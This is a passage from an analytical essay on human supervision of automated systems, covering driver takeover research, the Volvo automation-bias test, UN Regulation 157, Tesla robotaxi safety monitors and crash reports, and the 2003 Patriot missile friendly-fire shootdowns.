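Drivers may first act well before they understand the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes the first touch of the controls from the first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal goes down more than 10%. The time to the first touch hardly changes between situations, probably because the touch is largely a reflex. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore reveals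 little about how well the driver is coping with a difficult scene.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how understanding of a traffic scene grows with viewing time. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, and afterwards participants placed the other cars on a map of the road and estimated each one's speed relative to their own car. Errors in the number and position of the cars shrank with viewing time and levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Errors in relative speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

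A driver who swerves into the next lane after 2.7 seconds may therefore know that a car is there but not how fast it is approaching. Many emergencies require less awareness of traffic than the test did, since a driver who only has to brake for an obstacle ahead doesn't need to know what is in all three lanes.

Drivers take longer still to steer steadily. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or when they had been looking away. They steered more smoothly after the regular, predictable handovers.

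Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes, so faster takeovers aren't necessarily better. Haste may explain some of this, but drivers in urgent situations also have to react quickly and brake or swerve hard.

On real roads, danger often increases briefly after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers who used driver assistance in their everyday driving, mostly in North America. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres such as turns and measured danger by *time to collision*, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these,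 time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

A falling time to collision does not by itself mean that the driver is braking too gently. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so that time to collision is 2 seconds. To avoid hitting a car that holds its speed, the driver needs a deceleration of more than

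*closing speed² / (2 × distance) = 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 metres per second squared*

Time to collision rises immediately only if the driver brakes harder than twice that, 5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 4 will avoid the crash with 7.5 metres to spare, yet time to collision keeps falling for about half a second. The figures from Wang and Zhou therefore don't show that most drivers responded badly, but they do show that the time budget has to cover more than the takeover time, because the danger remains after the driver first presses the brake.

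### The Volvo experiment

All of this assumes that a driver who sees the danger will act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, on a track near Gothenburg. The 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90, the model Uber had converted, while it followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The automation drove almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object ahead.

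The first 30 participants received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the object by itself. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at least once. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one participant was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers tried to make these participants better supervisors. All had a display that reminded them to look at the road, for instance after they looked away for 3.4 seconds. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the car's limits and the driver's responsibility. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more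 than five seconds.

The object was either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from about 200 metres, as they came over a crest. The car in front then hid it until about 60 metres remained, or 3 seconds at 70 km/h. At the braking rate police calculated for Tempe, a car stops from that speed in about 21 metres, so drivers had about 2 seconds to start braking. They could also steer around the object, and most did.

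| Preparation | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to look at the road | 16 | 5 |
| Training, reminders to look at the road | 30 | 7 |
| Training, reminders to look at the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that either the training or the hands-on-wheel rule helped.

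The reminders improved attention. Drivers who had them kept their eyes on the road 93% of the time in a five-second stretch shortly before the object, compared with 76% for those without. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021) and found that all but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. But a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered.

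When asked afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but thought the car would go around the bag. Another thought at first that "it might handle this" and realised too late that it would not. Several assumed the car would brake for an obstacle because, for the previous half hour, it had kept its lane and distance without error and braked for the car in front. This was a poor inference, because being able to follow a moving car is weak evidence of being able to detect a bag, and most of them had heard in training that the car could not detect one.

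### Why trust explains the crashes better than attention

Pipkorn and colleagues compared drivers who said they had trusted the car to handle the object (high trust) with those who had not (low trust). Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 21 crashed, while none of the 30 low-trust drivers did. Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time. The median driver showed surprise 7.6 seconds before reaching the object in the high-trust group and 7.3 seconds before in the low-trust group. But the low-trust drivers began steering 1.9 seconds before the object, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. Trust seems to have delayed steering by about 0.8 seconds, after drivers had noticed the problem and while they were deciding whether to act.

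This is automation bias. Reminders to look at the road could not correct it, because these drivers were looking at an object in their lane and still relied on the car. An attentive operator in Tempe could have lost time in the same way.

Attention still played some part. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the training, 38% had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. Ten of all 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the car in front swerved, although they had been looking at it. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who did not, though the difference could be due to chance. Most plausibly, trust put drivers at risk, and how early they noticed the object then helped determine which of them hit it.

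The trust ratings are weaker evidence because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just run into a rubbish bag may find "I trusted the car" a comfortable explanation. A few drivers also said that a crash on a test track probably would not have been dangerous, and two chose not to intervene. This may have raised the crash rate, but it cannot explain why so many of the others said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

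*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports the same pattern in another simulator experiment. Automation made little consistent difference to how soon drivers looked at a hazard, but they began their first manoeuvre later than when driving themselves, and with a smaller margin before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became acute, whereas those supervising the automation tended to react once it had.

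### Failures with and without a warning

The Volvo drivers were delayed by uncertainty about whether the car would deal with the situation, and a takeover request makes clear that it will not. In later test-track experiments from the same line of research, drivers coped better with the same kind of event when they received a request first.

Within the same experiment, drivers who received a takeover request responded about 0.6 seconds faster than those who did not. The averages across all the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled hide this benefit, with groups responding in 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 seconds with one. This is because drivers without a request were mostly supervising Level 2 cars and so were already watching the road, while many of those with a request were reading or watching a film.

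Average response times also leave out the worst result of a silent failure, which is no response at all. In tests with 16 drivers, Victor and colleagues made the car drift slowly into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six drivers did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. The track had no oncoming traffic, but on a public road this might have been long enough for a head-on collision. The drift did not make the group cautious for long, since five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag 15 minutes later.

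A car can warn its driver only about failures it detects. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 dangerous takeovers in which a car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded signals. The recordings can't show which component was at fault, and the car may have had other data that wasn't logged. But if its software did not register the vehicle ahead, that vehicle could not have triggered a takeover request.

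### Whether the results apply to real supervisors

Participants in an experiment expect something to happen, and this makes them faster. In 92 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the same people went through more than one condition, and a second takeover was one second faster than the first. A real supervisor who meets one dangerous failure in several years is always like a participant facing a first takeover, so the published average times are probably too low. Victor and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling participants that the study was about their experience of autonomous driving, but the participants were on a test track with two researchers in the car and almost certainly knew it was not an ordinary trip.

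Most experiments are also small. Many have about 20 participants, and a random sample of that size has a 36% chance of containing nobody from the slowest 5% of drivers:

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

The Volvo figure of 28% comes from 76 drivers, so the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Even at 19%, far too many attentive drivers fail to act to rely on them as the only safeguard.

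Only five of the pooled experiments used real cars. Drivers in a simulator face no physical danger, so they may hurry less, and Zhang and colleagues trust simulators more for the direction of an effect than for its exact size. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, notes that simulator studies repeatedly find worse driving after a period of automation, but that nobody knew how far this holds in real traffic. Their test-track study had 17 participants.

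Data from real cars suggest that simulators exaggerate the average delay. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These were test drivers instructed to watch the road, so the figures also bear on the objection that ordinary drivers are not trained supervisors, since professionals do appear to respond faster.

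Still, this comparison favours the professionals. Their employers supplied the times, and many of the takeovers were routine, in cars that disengaged often enough to keep drivers ready. A fast average in those conditions does not show how the same people would respond to a rare silent failure. Half an hour of training without practice did not protect Volvo's employees, but Uber trained its operators for three weeks. Other experiments bear on whether practice works better.

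### The ten-second transition demand

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, sets legal requirements for the kind of handovers to the driver that these experiments study. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It first limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

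When the driver must take back control, the system issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. A severe fault can trigger the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

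Ten seconds is a reasonable allowance for the takeover itself. It is almost four times the average in the meta-analysis, and few groups took longer on average. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in various experiments from the time budgets those experiments recommended. The average takeover was 2.65 seconds and the average margin was 6 seconds, which add up to less than nine seconds.

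But the recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, and the 15-second figure comes from an experiment at 60 km/h, the speed limit in the original regulation. Some drivers also need more than 15 seconds. Wang and Zhou cite a simulator study in which takeovers without time pressure lasted between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes come from the extreme cases.

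Giving drivers much more time would create other problems. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The car would also have to detect, from further away, situations it can't handle, because in ten seconds it travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h before it begins to slow down.

The data give less support to the idea that a driver is fully back in control after ten seconds. By then, people in the viewing-time experiment knew roughly where the other cars were but were still improving their estimates of speed. Steady steering took more than 30 seconds. The system may also hand over sooner than ten seconds, once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and appears attentive, which can happen after two or three seconds. Cameras and sensors can check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are on the wheel, but nine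 of the 30 Volvo drivers who had reminders to keep them there still crashed. Drivers who have just received a transition demand at least know that they must act. The regulation gives the least protection to drivers who grab the wheel quickly and pass the check before they understand the traffic, because the automation then stops driving.

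## Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis, 2025–2026

When Tesla began offering rides in self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put the supervisor in the front passenger seat. Uber's operator in Tempe and the drivers in the takeover experiments had sat behind a steering wheel. Tesla launched with about a dozen cars, each with an employee it called a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

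### What the monitor could do

The passenger seat has no steering wheel or pedals. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the monitors had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. One button, "Stop in Lane" on the central touchscreen, halted the car where it was.

Another possible control was the door button. Passengers noticed that monitors kept a hand over the button that opens the door in an ordinary Tesla Model Y, and Torque News reported that many believed Tesla had turned it into an emergency switch. This is plausible because Tesla's guide for police and fire crews, the *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), states that the car leaves automatic mode and parks when someone opens a cabin door or a passenger unfastens a seatbelt. But the guide recommends this as a way to keep a stationary car from moving off, so it does not establish what a moving car would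 do.

The touchscreen command worked at least once in the first days of service. Futurism describes a video by Dave Lee, a Tesla investor, in which his robotaxi turned towards the kerb to drop him off while a UPS truck was reversing into the same spot. The car did not react to the truck, and the monitor tapped "Stop in Lane" in time to prevent a collision.

Stopping was the right response to the truck, but it can also leave a car in danger. Fortune (2025) describes another video from the launch, in which a robotaxi hesitated at a junction, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line to reach a turning lane. If the monitor had pressed "Stop in Lane" while the robotaxi was on the wrong side of the road, the car would have stopped in the path of oncoming traffic, whereas someone at the wheel could have steered back.

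The monitor also could not get a stuck car moving again from the passenger seat. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* reports that one monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, climb into the driver's seat and turn left into a car park. Electrek (2025) argued that Tesla had chosen the passenger seat "purely for optics" and that this choice made the service less safe.

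Electrek reported that Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat when it extended the service to highways on 1 September 2025. The change may not have covered every trip, because later that year Electrek still described a monitor "with a finger on a kill switch". Tesla began running some cars without monitors on 22 January 2026, but others still carried them that spring. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

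### The 17 crash reports

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla at first redacted its descriptions of its crashes, arguing that publishing them would harm it financially, but released them in May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces all 17 descriptions, and in every crash the Tesla had a monitor aboard.

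The table sorts the crashes by what a monitor could have done about them.

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed (mph) | Could a monitor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 | 0–2 | Almost certainly not |
| The software drove into a fixed or parked object | 6 | 1–18 | In most cases, if the monitor could see the object |
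| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 8–9 | Possibly |
| A dog or a reversing car moved into the Tesla's path | 2 | 6–27 | Probably not; the car was already slowing and steering away |

In five of the first seven crashes, the other road user ran into the back of the Tesla. A stop button cannot help when the car has already stopped, and a monitor with pedals could rarely have moved it out of the way in time. These included the most serious crash for a monitor, in which an SUV hit a Tesla creeping forward at 2 mph while giving way. The monitor later reported pain and sought medical attention.

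The six collisions with fixed or parked objects involved two kerbs, a wooden pole, a metal chain, a parked tow truck and the hitch of a trailer that stuck out into the street. Four of the collisions happened at 6 mph or less. At 6 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in the 1.1 seconds an average driver takes to brake for an unexpected object, then another 1.2 metres as it stops gently. A monitor who recognised the danger 4 or 5 metres away would have had time to stop the car, and at 1 mph half a metre would have been enough.

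The monitors probably had more trouble seeing the danger than reacting to it. The pole was behind a reversing car, and one of the kerbs touched a rear tyre. Cars also come close to kerbs and poles when they park correctly, so a monitor can't easily tell from the distance that something is wrong. In the trailer crash, at 18 mph, a small steering correction might have saved the mirror. A monitor with only a stop button would have had to recognise the danger about 12 metres away, even with full braking.

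One of the six crashes was hardly the monitor's fault, because uneven pavement had punctured a tyre and the car was already pulling over when the tyre touched the kerb. A monitor could therefore plausibly have prevented at most seven of the 17 crashes, including two in which a remote operator was in control.

### Two crashes with a person driving remotely

In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped on the right-hand side of a street and failed to resume driving. The monitor asked for support, and a remote operator took over, turned the car left across the street, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists a minor injury. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was presumably the monitor.

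Before the second crash, in January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took control of the stationary car, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the left front wing and tyre.

O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, places the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes. This conflicts with Electrek's report that monitors sat in the passenger seat until September. If Electrek is right, the monitor in the July crash was not at the wheel, which may be why a remote operator had to move the car.

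Both monitors were on board while someone else was driving, and the reports do not mention any attempt to intervene. To prevent the January crash, a monitor with a 1.1-second response would have had to act more than 5 metres before the barricade, even if the car then braked fully. From there, the remote operator could still have stopped comfortably, so the monitor had little reason to doubt that the operator would. The monitor may have waited for the operator to brake, as many of the Volvo drivers waited for their car to brake.

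### Driving a car remotely and advising it

A remote operator has the same steps to complete as a supervisor in the car, plus a network delay in each direction:

*remote takeover time = delay of the video + ordinary takeover time + delay of the command*

If each delay is 0.15 seconds, the two add up to 0.3 seconds. In that time a car travels 1.2 metres at 9 mph and almost 6 metres at 44 mph, the speed of the Tempe crash. This is one reason to allow remote driving only at low speed. O'Kane reports that Tesla told lawmakers its operators may drive a car only below 10 mph, and that this lets the company move a badly placed vehicle promptly without waiting for someone to reach it.

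A speed limit makes the delay matter less, but it does not improve the operator's view. In May 2026, a Tesla stopped on a dead-end road in Houston and a remote operator tried to get it out. The car went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* points out that remote drivers have limited awareness of the surroundings and cannot feel how the vehicle moves.

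Remote supervision saves staff only if each person looks after several cars. That person cannot watch all of them closely, so each car has to recognise that it needs help, and the operator then starts with little situation awareness. Calls can also overlap. If one operator covers ten cars and each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, then during any call the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help is

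*1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24%*

Remote operators can help a car that is waiting safely at the kerb, but this queue makes them too slow to replace a monitor with a stop button when a car is seconds from hitting something. According to Tesla's guide for first responders, a robotaxi that loses its connection automatically tries to pull over at the nearest safe place.

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from elsewhere, from *remote assistance*, in which a person advises the software. An adviser might tell a stuck car which side of a roadworks barrier to take. Bad advice can still send the car the wrong way, but the software does the driving and can brake for an obstacle the adviser has missed, so a delay of a few tenths of a second matters much less than in remote driving.

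Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it uses only remote assistance. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, quoted by Electrek, it wrote that its staff offer guidance that the software can accept or reject. It described one exception: specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo said it had never used this function outside training.

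Crash reports are consistent with that account. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found no mention of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox since 2021. Tesla had reported five such crashes by the autumn of 2026. In four of them, the operator took over after the car had stopped or could not continue.

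Lambert (2026) observes in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Companies file these reports only after crashes, so the data leave out takeovers that ended without one. Tesla does not disclose how many remote takeovers went well, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they fail.

### Crashes after the monitors left

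Most of the later reports resemble the first 17. In May 2026, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a car park and hit a thin metal chain at 5 mph, eight months after another had done the same in Austin. Tesla reported two crashes between mid-June and mid-July. In both, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026). In September, a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and one of its two passengers reported seeking medical care.

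Motorhead counted 43 crashes by the end of September, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla had reported about 380,000 driverless miles by July, and Motorhead puts the total through September at nearly 2 million. Motorhead presents the rise in monthly crashes as a sign of declining safety, but if both mileage figures are right, driverless crashes per mile fell.

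In early September, Tesla also began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation the next day into Tesla's certification of the vehicle. The passenger now controls the emergency switch, a Stop button on the ceiling. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, pressing it requests that the car pull over immediately and connects the passenger to support. Passengers are not trained in when to press it and have no duty to watch the road. The car also takes longer to stop if it has to pull over first than if it stops in its lane.

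Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months. Four of them happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a test driver.

### What the crash count leaves out

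The crash reports don't show how many crashes the monitors prevented, because they include only crashes that happened. The public knows about the UPS truck incident only because a passenger was filming. Ten crashes could result from ten dangerous failures, with the monitor catching none, or from 1,000 failures, with the monitor catching 99%. Without a monitor, the car would be fairly safe in the first case but extremely dangerous in the second. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how often monitors intervened and what would have happened otherwise. Tesla has consistently refused to publish its intervention rates, according to Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' keep crashing despite 'safety monitors'*.

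Published crash rates should be interpreted cautiously. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash about four times as often.

This comparison is unfair to Tesla in one respect, because the 14 crashes include scrapes that few drivers would report to anyone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its crashes would be that serious, or one every 260,000 miles. But the comparison also favors Tesla by an unknown amount, because monitors were on board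 to prevent crashes throughout those miles.

Motorhead's figures work out to about one crash every 83,000 miles without a monitor, so at face value the cars crashed less often after the monitors were removed. Better software or easier routes could explain the difference, and with so few crashes it could also be chance, so it is not evidence that the monitors were useless.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that its driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The cars had already had several reportable crashes by then, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. Still, even Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, concluded from the crash descriptions that most of the first 17 crashes were not the software's fault.

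### Injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox

A supervisor in the car also shares its risks, including injury from emergency braking. TechCrunch examined US workplace-safety records and found that Waymo and Zoox test cars had injured at least 24 test drivers in 2024 and 2025, mostly by braking or swerving suddenly. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) attributes 16 of the cases to Waymo's contractors and up to eight to Zoox. The injuries included whiplash, sprains and back pain.

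Some of the injuries were serious. Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that a test driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after a Waymo car braked for no known reason. Another test driver missed 175 days after a car braked hard for children in its path, according to Richman (2026) in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. In a third case, a fast-turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

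Drivers who brake for themselves can brace because they know the stop is coming. A supervisor in a self-driving car that reacts within a few tenths of a second may feel the braking before seeing the reason for it. Zoox drivers described hard stops for debris that did not exist. They also reported "nogo" events, in which an internal fault shuts down the whole driving system and the car brakes abruptly, even at high speed. Uber required its operators to keep their hands close to the wheel, which lets them take over faster but also means a sudden turn can injure their hands.

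Uber had added its one-second pause to avoid this kind of needless braking. But faster braking protects people outside the car, and in the case of the children it may have prevented something much worse than the driver's injury. Zoox told TechCrunch that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Waymo said safety was its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with people at the wheel. In July 2026, Zoox test drivers said their cars still braked too hard.

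## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two aircraft from its own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at those classified as hostile. The supervisors sit at screens in a van. People can die if the crew fires needlessly or wrongly holds fire, whereas a test driver whose car brakes needlessly may get whiplash.

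Much of the public analysis comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. He began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and after the shootdowns he led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

### Two ways to fire

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer helps the operators choose targets but fires only when one of them authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which puts the operator "on the loop". In either mode, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

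Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence how the computer handles a particular target. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an early-1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept almost any risk of error and the computer would have little else to mistake for a warhead.

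Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets, drones and several kinds of missile. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army had upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them. The Army left the war confident in automatic mode, although scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

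### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. In 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to these conditions.

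At that ratio, even a very low error rate per flight produces a high error rate per shot. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft:

*mistaken engagements per friendly flight = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%*

*mistaken engagements per engagement = 2 / 11 ≈ 18%*

The first figure somewhat overstates Patriot's accuracy, because not every flight passed within range of a battery. But a crew looking at a target on the screen needs the second figure. Patriot would have had to fire at no friendly aircraft in the whole campaign to bring that figure below one in ten. Crews were therefore supervising a machine that could classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about a large share of the targets it selected for firing.

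### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They sent the track an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") query and got no reply. They then launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

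Several protections had already failed before the crew made their decision.

| Protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted IFF reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Criteria for classifying a missile | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them |
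| Shared picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| The crew's judgement | Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on recognising false alarms |

The crew's check added less evidence than it appeared to, because a missing IFF reply was also one of the criteria the computer used to identify hostile missiles. The missing reply had therefore probably contributed to the classification it appeared to confirm. An independent check would have needed other evidence, such as information from a battalion headquarters that knew two Tornados were due home. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

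Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Ministry of Defence gives "about one minute", while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may cover different intervals, such as the whole time the track was on the screen and the final decision alone, but neither source defines its figure. The one-minute figure has better support because the British board had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the American investigators, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

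In under 10 seconds, the crew could look at the symbol, send the IFF query and fire. With a minute, they might also have had time to ask the neighbouring battery about the track. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Unlike the operator in Tempe, who acted too late, this crew may have acted too early. Their training encouraged this by teaching them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

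Accounts also differ on whether the crew or the computer fired the missile. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, also concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense". If the official accounts are right, a person repeated the computer's mistake and decided to fire, so requiring human approval would not have prevented the launch.

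### The F-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Batteries kept the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready, so standby served as the emergency switch.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. The battalion's tactical director, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

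The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own radar seeker as it nears its target and destroys the target by colliding with it. Its seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found an F-18 that happened to be in the area, and the interceptor hit the plane.

Hawley's earlier report and the Defense Science Board both describe this as an aircraft misclassified as a ballistic missile. His later, more specific account suggests that the crew were looking at a target that did not exist. An IFF query to empty sky would bring no reply, just as a query to a real missile would bring none.

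The tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The layout of the controls made this an easy mistake. Making a launcher ready is a routine step that a careful officer might order early to save time, but in automatic mode it removed the only barrier to firing. Uber's red knob in Tempe had a similar flaw, since it looked like an emergency stop but did not stop the car.

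The Army later corrected this with a setting called Weapon Safe, which made preparing to fire and deciding to fire separate steps. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, explains that the setting prevents automatic fire as standby did, without standby's disadvantages, and requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

### Whether someone could have stopped the missile

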